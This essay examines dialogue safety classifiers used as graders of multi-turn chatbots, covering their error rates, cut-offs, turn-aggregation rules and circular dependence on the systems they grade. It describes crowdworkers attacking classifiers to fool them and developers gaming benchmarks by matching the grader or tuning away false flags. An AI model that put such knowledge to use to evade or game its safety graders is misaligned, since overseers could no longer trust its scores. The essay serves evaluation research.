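# Safety classifiers as graders of multi-turn chatbots, and the problem of circular evaluation

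## What a dialogue safety classifier is, and how it comes to grade chatbots

A dialogue safety classifier is a model that labels text from a conversation between a person and a chatbot as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm and a score. Developers build such classifiers to filter chatbots in live use. Researchers also run them over recorded conversations to measure how safe a chatbot is.

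In an invented conversation, a man tells a chatbot that his ex-partner has moved out and blocked his number, and the chatbot offers sympathy. He asks which gyms in a certain district open before six in the morning, and it lists three. He asks how far one of them is from the nearest station, and it tells him. Then he asks for a friendly note to that gym's front desk, asking whether a friend of his still comes to the Tuesday class, because he would like to surprise her. The chatbot writes it. Few people would object to any one of these eight messages, but over the whole conversation the chatbot is helping a man find a woman who has cut off contact with him.

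A classifier would get this conversation as a block of text, with a list of the harms that count, an instruction naming whose messages to assess, and a format for the answer. A good answer about the chatbot's messages would be the word "unsafe", the code of the category that covers stalking, and a score such as 0.9, which is the model's probability for "unsafe". Given only the last request and the last reply, the same classifier would very likely return "safe", since a note to a gym about a friend is ordinary. Some classifiers return more. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which handles conversations with images, rates the user and the assistant separately, lists the policies each violated, and gives a written reason for each rating.

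A turn is one message, by the user or by the chatbot, so the gym conversation has eight, though *LLaVAShield* counts a message and its reply together as one turn. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a user who pressed an AI companion towards a particular harm, and another judged the whole dialogue. Averaged over ten chatbots, the judge labelled 9.80% of dialogues unsafe when the companion replied once and 28.14% when it replied seven times. In 83.58% of the unsafe seven-reply dialogues, the first failure came after the first reply, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed most of them. However, the users were simulated, and seven replies give a chatbot more chances to fail than one.

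*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) observes that safety research still mainly evaluates single turns. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that also left out prompts whose danger depends on context. Its example is a question about what games 15-year-old boys like, which either a parent or a predator might ask. Much of what researchers know about graders therefore comes from single exchanges and may not apply to conversations like the one about the gym.

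Judging a conversation turn by turn can also give too much weight to one reply. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found that flags for psychological risk factors in multi-turn conversations tend to recur in the chatbot's next reply and to appear several at a time. It treats a single flag as insufficient evidence of psychological harm.

### Whose rules, and whose message

What counts as unsafe depends on a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with rules for what falls under each. The rules matter at least as much as the list. Those of *AILuminate* (2025), the successor to the v0.5 benchmark, do not allow a chatbot to encourage a bank robbery, but allow it to write a story in which a robber encourages his accomplice. Taxonomies also differ in what they cover. The one Liao and colleagues used for AI companions includes infidelity, which a general-purpose list of crimes, weapons and hate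 speech does not cover. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) criticizes safety classifiers and datasets for following different policies, which makes their labels conflict. Two graders can therefore disagree about a reply even when each applies its own rules correctly.

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. An LLM judge is a general language model that returns a verdict based on a rubric in its prompt. Guard models tend to be small and fast, but judges are easier to adapt to new criteria because only the rubric has to be edited.

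Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, made use of that flexibility. Their judges sorted user queries into safe, dual-use and unsafe, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refused, was helpful or carried warnings. The drawback of this flexibility was that the judges' labels varied widely. On the same single-turn queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge labelled 12.71% safe and another 80.94%. Llama Guard, which could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", labelled 64.2% safe. Part of the spread comes from the middle category, which the strictest judge used for most queries, but a reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell how much the others differed.

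Judging the user's message is a different task from judging the chatbot's reply. If a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells him to steal one from the zoo, only the reply is unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, separates the two tasks because users mostly ask for information and help while chatbots mostly provide them.

A user's message can signal danger even when the chatbot's reply is good, as when someone says they plan to kill themselves and the chatbot responds well and points them to a crisis line. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for mental health conversations that assesses only the user's messages, each with the full history before it. That makes sense for a tool meant to notice a person in crisis, but it would not work as a measure of the chatbot, because the number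 of flagged messages could stay the same however badly the chatbot answered them. A chatbot's score has to be based on its replies, with the user's messages as context.

### Gate and grader

A safety classifier can be used as a gate or as a grader. A gate runs inside the deployed system and blocks or changes replies. For instance, when MindGuard flags a message, the system sends the chatbot an extra instruction that triggers a safety response, such as pointing to crisis resources. A grader judges finished conversations without changing them, and its verdicts are used to score the tested system, meaning the chatbot together with any gate it contains. The simplest score is the measured unsafe rate, which is the share of replies or conversations that the grader flags.

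Moderating a chatbot and grading one call for much the same ability, and one model often does both. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a classifier that screens users' prompts and chatbots' responses, and can also detect unsafe responses when an application is being safety tested. A model built for grading can also come to be treated as a moderation tool. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists MD-Judge, a fine-tuned model released as the evaluator for a benchmark, alongside guard models used for moderation.

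Safety classifiers come to grade chatbots mainly because human labour is expensive. For the v0.5 benchmark, MLCommons gave each of 13 chatbots 43,090 single-turn prompts and collected 560,170 responses. Three trained annotators labelled 1,320 of these, about one in 424, and reported that the work took a lot of time even though the cases were fairly clear-cut. Llama Guard, which was designed as a safety filter, labelled all of them. MLCommons chose it because its weights were open, its design could be inspected, and the benchmark's developers could fine-tune it later.

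Other groups reason in the same way. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) uses GPT-4 and a small classifier trained on human labels, citing the time and resources that human evaluation takes. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) defends its LLM judge on cost, scale and consistency, and mentions the limited annotation budgets of academic groups. *AILuminate* grants that human evaluation typically gives the best labels, but adds that repeatable judgements are hard to get from it. Repeatability is a separate concern from cost, because a benchmark's scores could change with each new group of annotators even if every annotator is careful.

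*AILuminate* graded with a group of fine-tuned guard models and general models given a rubric. It kept the models' identities secret because a developer who knew them could install the same group as a gate and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe. That would be an extreme case of circularity, a dependence between the grader and the tested system that makes the score reflect their agreement as well as the system's safety.

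### A thousand replies

Even a grader with no connection to the tested system makes mistakes. Suppose people read 1,000 replies from a chatbot and judge 50 of them unsafe. Their verdicts are the reference labels, which count as correct when someone checks a grader. The grader then labels the same replies, and its mistakes are the labels that differ from the reference labels.

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
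|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Truly safe | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate**: the share of items that are truly unsafe, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. For a chatbot's replies this is also the true unsafe rate.
- **Sensitivity**, or recall: the share of truly unsafe items that the grader flags, 45 of 50, or 90%.
- **Specificity**: the share of truly safe items that it passes, 912 of 950, or 96%. The remaining 4% is the false positive rate.
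- **Precision**: the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, 45 of 83, or 54%.

The measured unsafe rate is 83 of 1,000, or 8.3%, against a true 5%. This grader looks good on sensitivity and specificity, and still almost half of its flags are wrong. The reason is that safe replies outnumber unsafe ones by 19 to 1, so a small share of the safe ones makes a large pile. Something similar happened in practice. When people checked 660 responses that Llama Guard had flagged in the single-turn v0.5 test, they found 358 unsafe, which is also 54%. (MLCommons had spread that sample across chatbots and kinds of hazard, so the precision over all flagged responses may differ.)

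Sensitivity is measured only on unsafe items and specificity only on safe ones, but precision also depends on the proportion of items that are unsafe. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were unsafe, the same grader would flag 9 of them and about 40 safe replies, so its precision would fall below 19%.

Test sets differ widely in their share of unsafe content. In the one that Farinhas and colleagues built, with psychologists playing patients over many turns, 3.7% of the 1,134 user messages were unsafe. In the one that Liao and colleagues used to test their own guard model, 62% of the examples were unsafe (528 of 857). A grader's precision on a set like the second would greatly overstate its precision on a set like the first.

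Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also misleads. The grader in the table is right on 957 of 1,000 replies, but a grader that never flagged anything would be right on 950. *Schützen* (2026), a safety test in Bulgarian and German with over 95,000 responses, used Llama Guard 3 to label responses safe or unsafe after comparing it with human judgements on a subset. On that subset, Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 88 to 89% but a recall of 52 to 57%. The recall appears to be an average over the safe and unsafe classes, and a grader that flags nothing would get 50% on such an average.

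Reported error rates do not always use the standard denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its automated judge had a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, which are 26 and 10 of the 270 responses that people checked. A false negative rate is usually the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge missed, and a false positive rate is usually the share of safe responses that it flagged. The reported precision implies about 195 unsafe responses and 75 safe ones, so both rates come to about 13% under the usual definitions.

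Many classifiers produce a score before a label, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which an item counts as unsafe. A lower cut-off catches more unsafe items but wrongly flags more safe ones. AUROC summarizes a classifier's performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

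On their multi-turn test set, Farinhas and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.982 for the larger MindGuard model and 0.970 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. With the cut-offs set so that each catches 90% of the unsafe messages, MindGuard wrongly flags 3.1% of the safe ones and Llama Guard 3 flags 6.6%. On the 950 safe replies in the table, those rates would mean 29 false flags for MindGuard and 63 for Llama Guard 3. The test set has only about 42 unsafe messages, so a single message changes sensitivity by over two points, and I would not rely on the exact gap. But classifiers with similarly high AUROCs can clearly still produce quite different scores.

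Now suppose the developer of the chatbot in the table adjusts its style, and the 38 harmless replies stop triggering the grader. The measured unsafe rate drops from 8.3% to 4.5%, but all 50 unsafe replies remain. The score has improved without the chatbot becoming safer, which violates one of the requirements for a grading system in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*: "A better score should mean a safer model."

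## How the classifiers are built

To build a safety classifier, developers write a taxonomy, collect conversations, label them, choose a model, train it on the labels, and set a cut-off for its score. Almost everything these steps produce could also be used to train a chatbot, and the more a classifier shares with the chatbot it grades, the less independent it is.

### Taxonomy

The first version of Llama Guard had six categories of harm, each with a short description of what counts as a violation. Most of the descriptions are broad, but the one for suicide and self-harm contains a precise rule. When a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues treat any reply that does not link to health resources as a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

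A developer could put the same rule in a chatbot's instructions, or train the chatbot on replies that follow it. The chatbot would then include a link every time, and would probably pass even when the rest of its reply was cold or unhelpful.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. Its categories include copyright violations and false information about governments, which are not among Llama Guard's six. It also reports whether a reply is a refusal. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and extracts the safety label, category and refusal label from its text output.

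### Conversations

A classifier needs many unsafe examples to learn from, and ordinary conversations contain few, so early researchers had people write them. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers attack a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and had workers attack it again. Workers earned a point each time they fooled the classifier, up to five, and their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

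The attacks also produced different training data. When workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with at most 2.6% of the messages that fooled the classifier in any round. Many of the messages that fooled it relied on negation, figures of speech or knowledge of the world, so a classifier based on swear words would have missed them.

In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation between two people and had to continue it with something offensive. The task was easier, and the average score rose to 2.89, because a message that is harmless alone can be hurtful as a reply. For example, after one speaker said they loved to read, a worker answered, "reading the menu doesnt count".

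Dinan and colleagues used these messages to measure how much reading the earlier turns improves a classifier's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. For a classifier built on BERT, a small pretrained language model, F1 rose from 56.8% to 60.5% when it read the earlier turns and the new message as one text. When the input also marked where the history ended and the new message began, F1 rose from 59.0% to 66.4%.

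A simpler classifier, which averages the vectors of all the words it reads, got worse when given the history, dropping from 37.1% to 23.6%. Averaging probably lets the older messages outweigh the new one. BERT's gains may be larger than they would be in ordinary conversations, because workers wrote these messages to get past classifiers that saw no history.

People had written all of those messages. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) instead asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots. Each conversation had 14 turns. The worker marked each chatbot reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those.

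On test conversations from this collection, the best classifier trained only on older data had an F1 of 61.5%. With the new data, a classifier that read one message at a time reached 78.3%, and one that also read the earlier turns reached 80.8%. Reading the earlier turns therefore added 2.5 points, while the new training data added about 17. Part of those 17 points comes from training on conversations collected in the same way as the test conversations. The F1 also pools messages by workers with messages by chatbots, so it doesn't show how well the classifier does on the chatbots' messages, which matter most for grading chatbots.

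Xu and colleagues also used safety classifiers to change a chatbot's training data. If a classifier flagged either the last message in a training conversation or the reply that the chatbot was supposed to imitate, they replaced that reply with a change of subject, such as a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. The chatbot therefore learned to change the subject in the kinds of conversations that the classifier flagged, including those flagged by mistake.

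Later developers relied more on language models to write the examples. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took only the opening messages from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. A Llama model then wrote new replies, including both cooperative responses and refusals. Llama Guard accepts conversations with any number of turns, but its 13,997 original training and test examples are all single exchanges.

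Qwen3Guard's training set is much larger, with over 1.19 million samples written by people and by language models. Some dangerous requests are paired with harmless ones of the same form, so that the classifier does not learn to treat a phrase like "how to make" as a sign of danger. Unsafe replies were harder to get, because chatbots with safety training rarely write them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes generating them with a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

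A chatbot's developer can also train on such conversations, with or without the classifier's labels. Anthropic's conversations are public, so a chatbot may well have been trained on the same opening messages as Llama Guard. If it learned to refuse them, a test made of similar messages would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

Training a classifier on long conversations takes a lot of compute. To detect danger at any point, the classifier needs one example that ends after the first exchange, another after the second, and so on. If each user message has U tokens (words or pieces of words) and each reply has R, a conversation of n exchanges produces (U + R)(1 + 2 + … + n) tokens of training data, or (U + R) × n(n + 1)/2. Doubling the number of exchanges roughly quadruples the number of tokens.

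*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) cut this to about nU by dropping the chatbot's replies and giving the classifier a single list of the user's messages. For 779 conversations with an average of 10.6 user messages, the lists took 169,000 tokens, compared with 15.7 million for the usual method. The effect on recall varied with the classifier and the format of the list. On a multi-turn test, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% with one format but fell to 33.6% and 30.6% with the other two. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 75.1% to below 25% with all three.

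Recall also does not measure how many safe conversations a classifier flags, so even the 93.8% recall does not show that the method works well. A classifier that never sees the chatbot's replies may help catch malicious users, but it cannot grade those replies.

### Labels

Inan and colleagues had every message and reply in Llama Guard's data labeled by Meta's own red team, which attacks AI systems to find their failures. Some categories had very few examples. Only 96 of the 13,997 replies fell under suicide and self-harm. A quarter of the data went to testing, which leaves about 72 of those replies for training, compared with roughly 3,200 for criminal planning.

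Qwen3Guard's training data has over a million samples, too many for people to label them all. Instead, several Qwen models labelled the data and voted, with a small set of human labels as a reference. Their combined labels agreed well with the human ones, with an F1 above 0.9 on examples that people had labelled. However, most of what the classifier learned about safety still came from other Qwen models, and voting does not correct mistakes that those models share.

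The "controversial" label required another step because few examples had it. The developers split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the developers marked an example as controversial if the strict and lenient models disagreed on it. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on how the strict model was trained. It says that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, but describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples.) The developers then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the remaining labels.

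A developer can use the same labelling models to choose which replies a chatbot should imitate. The chatbot and its grader would then both have learned from those models' labels, and the grader would tend to rate as safe the kinds of unsafe reply that the models had mislabelled.

### Model and training

The early classifiers ended in a layer with two possible outputs, safe and offensive. They learned their taxonomy only from labeled examples, so changing it required retraining. Llama Guard instead receives its categories in the prompt, along with the conversation, and generates a verdict that begins with "safe" or "unsafe".

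The score comes from the way language models write. Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and converts these into probabilities that add up to 1. In Llama Guard's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are one token each, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the classifier's score. If z(u) and z(s) are the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe", and every other token is negligible, then

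p(unsafe) = e^z(u) / (e^z(u) + e^z(s)).

Equal raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" give 0.5, and a raw score that is 2 higher for "unsafe" gives 0.88. A conversation that gets 0.3 would normally get the label "safe", but it ranks above one that gets 0.01. A user who wants to catch more unsafe conversations can lower the cut-off to 0.2, which would flag it.

Including the taxonomy in the prompt is useful only if the model's answer depends on it. A model trained on thousands of unsafe replies about theft could learn to flag theft regardless of what the prompt lists. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues removed categories from the prompt at random during training. When they removed the one that a reply violated, they changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorize them. A model trained this way should label the same reply about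 stealing unsafe when the prompt lists criminal planning and safe when it does not, and other developers can put in their own categories.

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, take this further. They read a policy supplied at run time and reason about it in writing before they give a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models had to label each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from, and 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking. Under this scoring rule, the larger model could have got more than half of its individual labels right and still scored 46.3%.

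This design is useful for grading because an evaluator can change the policy without collecting new labels. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow and expensive to run over large amounts of content. Speed matters less for grading finished conversations, which can be done overnight, than for screening messages while a user waits.

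People can check the written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including wording that does not match the policy the model was asked to apply. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model followed that policy.

All these guard models are built from language models that also serve as chatbots: Llama Guard from Llama 2, Qwen3Guard from Qwen3, and gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. The finished classifier can also be used to train a chatbot. Qwen3Guard's developers used its outputs as a reward when they trained Qwen3-4B to be safer.

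### The cut-off

Qwen3Guard lets its user choose between a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. This choice can matter more than model size. On users' messages from the ToxicChat dataset, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 69.5% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On the Aegis dataset, whose rules are stricter, strict mode scores higher, at 90.8% compared with 76.3% for loose mode. Doubling the model to 8 billion parameters changes each of these four figures by less than a point.

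The two modes' scores are usually closer on chatbots' replies, but the averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* still use the better mode for each dataset. Someone grading a new chatbot cannot know which mode is better without reference labels for some of its replies, so the averages somewhat overstate the scores a user would get.

Developers can also change a classifier's strictness through its training data, without changing the cut-off. When Qwen3Guard's developers doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model began to pass borderline messages it had flagged before. A cut-off of 0.5 can therefore be stricter in one classifier than in another, and a new version of a grader could change a chatbot's unsafe rate even if the taxonomy stays the same.

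A chatbot trained with a safety classifier can learn the classifier's cut-off for safe content as well as its categories. In one version of the training for Qwen3-4B, the chatbot got a reward only when Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its reply as safe, so content labelled controversial counted against it.

### MindGuard from start to finish

The documentation for MindGuard, the classifier for mental health conversations, is unusually complete and covers all six steps. Farinhas and colleagues wrote its taxonomy with psychologists, using three classes: safe, self-harm, and harm to others. Clinicians have different duties in the two unsafe cases. When a patient might hurt themselves, the clinician assesses the risk and makes a safety plan with them. When a patient makes a credible threat against someone else, the clinician can be obliged to protect that person or report the threat.

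The safe class includes many messages that a general-purpose classifier might flag, such as those about past trauma, depression without suicidal thoughts, and phrases like "I'm drowning in work". A mental health chatbot's instructions could include the same three classes, and the chatbot would then use the same criteria as MindGuard to decide which messages need a crisis response.

To produce the conversations, the team wrote about 300 scenarios with help from clinical experts. Each describes a patient's background, mood and way of writing, and how the risk should develop. In one, a lonely person makes small talk for five messages, becomes ambiguous in the sixth and seventh, and first expresses a wish to die in the eighth. A language model called GLM-4.6 played the patient. Two models fine-tuned for mental health conversations played the clinician without seeing the scenario, so they could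 answer naturally. These dialogues would also be convenient for training a mental health chatbot, since they include the clinician's replies.

GLM-4.6 also labelled the resulting 5,812 user messages. It labelled each conversation five times, and the majority decided the label. Voting removes mistakes that the model makes only sometimes, but not those it makes every time. Because the five votes come from one model, they are not independent, so voting reduces errors less than it would with independent votes, where a 10% error rate per vote would fall below 1%. GLM-4.6 also wrote the patients' messages, which may have made them easier for it to label than messages by real people.

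The labeller also received all the user's messages in a conversation at once, while MindGuard receives only the history up to the message it is judging. In the scenario about the lonely person, GLM-4.6 could label the sixth message as unsafe because of what the user wrote in the eighth. Training on such labels might help MindGuard detect early signs of a crisis, but it might equally make it flag ambiguous messages that aren't usually followed by one.

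The developers then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard on these labels, going through the data three times. MindGuard's general ability to judge safety therefore comes largely from Qwen models, and its clinical distinctions come from GLM-4.6 applying the psychologists' rules. A chatbot built on a Qwen or GLM model has some connection to MindGuard.

For the test set, ten licensed psychologists played patients in 25-minute conversations with a real clinician model. Three other psychologists labelled each user message with the preceding conversation in view, and saw the chatbot's reply only after submitting their label. Unlike GLM-4.6, they didn't know what came later, so their labels are a closer match for MindGuard's task. The test set contains 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations.

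The table shows how several classifiers did on them.

| Classifier | AUROC | False positives at 90% sensitivity | False positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |

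MindGuard 8B was fine-tuned from Qwen3Guard 8B, so comparing the two gives an idea of what fine-tuning added. With fewer than 6,000 labelled messages, the false positive rate at 90% sensitivity fell from 15.0% to 3.1%. Some of that gain comes from a difference in definitions, because Qwen3Guard used its own categories while the psychologists used MindGuard's. Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, were given MindGuard's categories in their prompts. The result fits OpenAI's advice to train a dedicated classifier for complex risks, and suggests that a few thousand labels can be enough in a narrow field.

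The very poor result for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard may be partly due to how Farinhas and colleagues scored it. They used the probability of "unsafe" when the model gives its label. If a model reasons first, the reasoning has usually determined the label by then, so the probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1. If more than a tenth of the unsafe messages get near-zero scores, the cut-off has to be so low that most safe messages are flagged too. The model could still be a reasonable grader when someone uses its labels instead of these probabilities.

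Because unsafe messages are rare in this set, precision at 90% sensitivity is only about 53% for MindGuard 8B and 34% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The 42 or so unsafe messages come from only 17 conversations, so a few difficult patients could change the ranking of the top classifiers.

The cut-offs behind these figures came from the test set itself. Each is the point at which the classifier catches 90% of the test set's unsafe messages, which are so few that about four hard cases determine the cut-off. A hospital or company using MindGuard would have to choose a cut-off on other data, and might then catch more or less than 90%. It could not safely use the training data, because GLM-4.6 wrote all of the training messages and about 38% of them are unsafe, compared with 3.7% in the test set.

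Farinhas and colleagues designed and tested MindGuard as a gate, and it judges only users' messages. The conversations already contain the replies, but turning MindGuard into a grader would require rules for what a clinician model must and must not do, labels for the replies in the training dialogues, and a test set in which psychologists judge replies as well.

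## How a conversation of many turns becomes one score

To score a whole conversation, an evaluator has to decide which messages the grader reads for each verdict, and how to combine the verdicts if there are several. Two evaluators who choose differently can get very different scores from the same classifier on the same conversations.

### What the grader reads

The simplest option is to judge only the chatbot's last reply, with the earlier messages as context. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that worked this way. Teams built classifiers from open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters to label replies as safe or unsafe. On a multilingual test set, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.9648. On another set, about the norms and laws of particular countries, no team beat the organizers' baseline, a 1-billion-parameter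 Llama Guard 3 with an AUROC of only 0.5126. Those items were single questions with replies, so the near-random result is weak evidence about long conversations. GPT-4o also labelled those items and one person checked the labels, so labelling mistakes may explain part of the result.

Judging only the last reply works when the test puts the dangerous request at the end. CoSafe, a dataset that supplied some of the competition's items, is designed this way. In other conversations the unsafe reply can come anywhere, so the evaluator has to judge every reply in the context of the conversation up to that point.

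Some evaluators judge every reply without the conversation history. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) turned 466 medical questions into conversations with four user messages and four replies. The chatbot always had the full conversation, but the judge received only the latest message and reply. This kept the scoring the same as in the single-turn benchmark they started from. This method would also miss the note to the gym.

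The remaining option is to give the grader the whole transcript and ask for one verdict. In CompanionSafe, the test of AI companions, Liao and colleagues had their judge look for one particular harm in each dialogue and cite the replies that showed it. The citations make the verdict easier to check. But a companion that avoids that harm and does something else harmful can still count as safe.

A long transcript may not fit in the grader's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Liao and colleagues, for example, trained their guard model on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, which must also cover the instructions and the taxonomy. If those take 1,200 tokens and each exchange takes 350, about 20 exchanges fit.

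The verdict can depend on which messages the evaluator cuts. In the gym conversation, dropping the oldest messages would remove the fact that the woman had blocked the man's number, and the remaining messages would look ordinary. The evaluator could instead split the transcript into overlapping pieces, but would then miss any harm that depends on two messages too far apart to fit in one piece.

Another option is to summarize the conversation and have the classifier judge the summary. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, tried this on conversations in which a user spreads a harmful aim over many innocent-looking questions. A small language model wrote the summaries. They barely helped Llama Guard 3, which missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations when it read the messages and 99.0% when it read the summaries. Qwen3Guard did slightly worse with summaries, missing 81.5% instead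 of 78.8%. Summaries written by a stronger model might work better.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the man in the gym conversation gets his note, then asks for a pancake recipe, and the chatbot gives him one. A grader that reads each of the chatbot's five replies along with the conversation before it might return 0.02 for the sympathy, 0.05 for the list of gyms, 0.10 for the distance to the station, 0.90 for the note and 0.03 for the recipe. With a cut-off of 0.5, the verdict on the conversation depends on the rule for turning these five scores into one.

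| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply, with its history | 0.03 | Safe |
| Mean of all replies | 0.22 | Safe |
| Worst reply | 0.90 | Unsafe |
| Any reply above the cut-off | 1 of 5 | Unsafe |
| Whole transcript at once (an invented score) | 0.85 | Unsafe |

The any-turn rule and the worst-turn rule always give the same verdict if they use the same cut-off, because some reply is above the cut-off exactly when the worst one is. The worst-turn rule also keeps the score, which distinguishes a borderline reply from a terrible one. The mean's weakness is that a chatbot can improve it by adding harmless replies. Ten more recipes would lower it to about 0.09, even though the man would still have his note.

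The score also depends on whether evaluators count unsafe replies or unsafe conversations. If a chatbot had a hundred conversations like this one, 20% of its replies and 100% of its conversations would be unsafe. Either figure could appear in a report as the "unsafe rate".

Sheoran and Hao's results show how much the scoring rule can change a comparison between real chatbots. They had a language model pressure GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give harmful medical answers, and reported the share of unsafe replies at each of the four turns. The table applies different rules to their figures.

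| Rule | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply only | 34.8% | 31.8% |
| Last reply only | 78.8% | 4.1% |
| Mean over the four replies | 67.2% | 18.7% |
| Any reply unsafe | at least 78.8% | at least 31.8% |

Sheoran and Hao emphasize that the two chatbots start out about equal and end up 19 times apart, which is true of the last reply. By the mean, GPT-4.1-mini is only 3.6 times worse. By the any-turn rule it can be at most about three times worse, since Claude gave an unsafe reply in at least 31.8% of its conversations and GPT-4.1-mini's rate cannot exceed 100%. The last reply is the right measure of whether persistence works for the user. The any-turn figure is a better measure of how often a patient gets bad advice at some point, and it makes Claude look much less safe than the last reply does.

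*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst-turn rule. The benchmark has 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each with 3 to 10 exchanges. A language model scores each reply from 1 to 10 on how well the chatbot identifies the danger, handles it and sticks to its position, and the dialogue gets the lowest score. The rationale is that one bad reply can undermine an entire conversation, which seems right for something like bomb-making instructions.

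However, the minimum of many noisy scores tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. Cao and colleagues count a score below 7 as a successful attack. Suppose a chatbot's replies all deserve an 8, but the judge gives a 6 by mistake one time in twenty. A dialogue with three replies then fails about 14% of the time and one with ten replies about 40% of the time, though the replies are equally good. Cao and colleagues report average scores between 6.6 and 8.4 for the combined Chinese and English data, so many replies are probably close enough to 7 for small errors to matter.

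### How false flags add up

The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. If a grader wrongly flags a safe reply with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n safe replies is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a grader of replies had MindGuard 8B's false positive rate of 3.1% (at 90% sensitivity), and each conversation had 17 replies, about the number of user messages per conversation in MindGuard's test set. The any-turn rule would then mark about 41% of completely safe conversations as unsafe (1 − 0.969^17 ≈ 0.41).

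| False positive rate per reply | 5 replies | 17 replies | 34 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3.1% | 15% | 41% | 66% |
| 6.6% | 29% | 69% | 90% |
| 15.0% | 56% | 94% | over 99% |

The 6.6% and 15.0% in the table are the false positive rates of Llama Guard 3 and of Qwen3Guard in strict mode on the same test set. To keep false alarms to 5% of conversations with 17 replies, a grader would need a false positive rate of 0.3% per reply, a tenth of MindGuard's. Raising the cut-off that far would probably make it miss many more unsafe replies. False alarms also make a chatbot with longer conversations look less safe than one with shorter ones, even if neither ever says anything unsafe.

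In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If a user keeps saying that work is killing them, a grader that misclassifies the phrase once will probably do so again. If the grader's input includes the conversation history, the text that caused the first error also stays in the input for every later reply.

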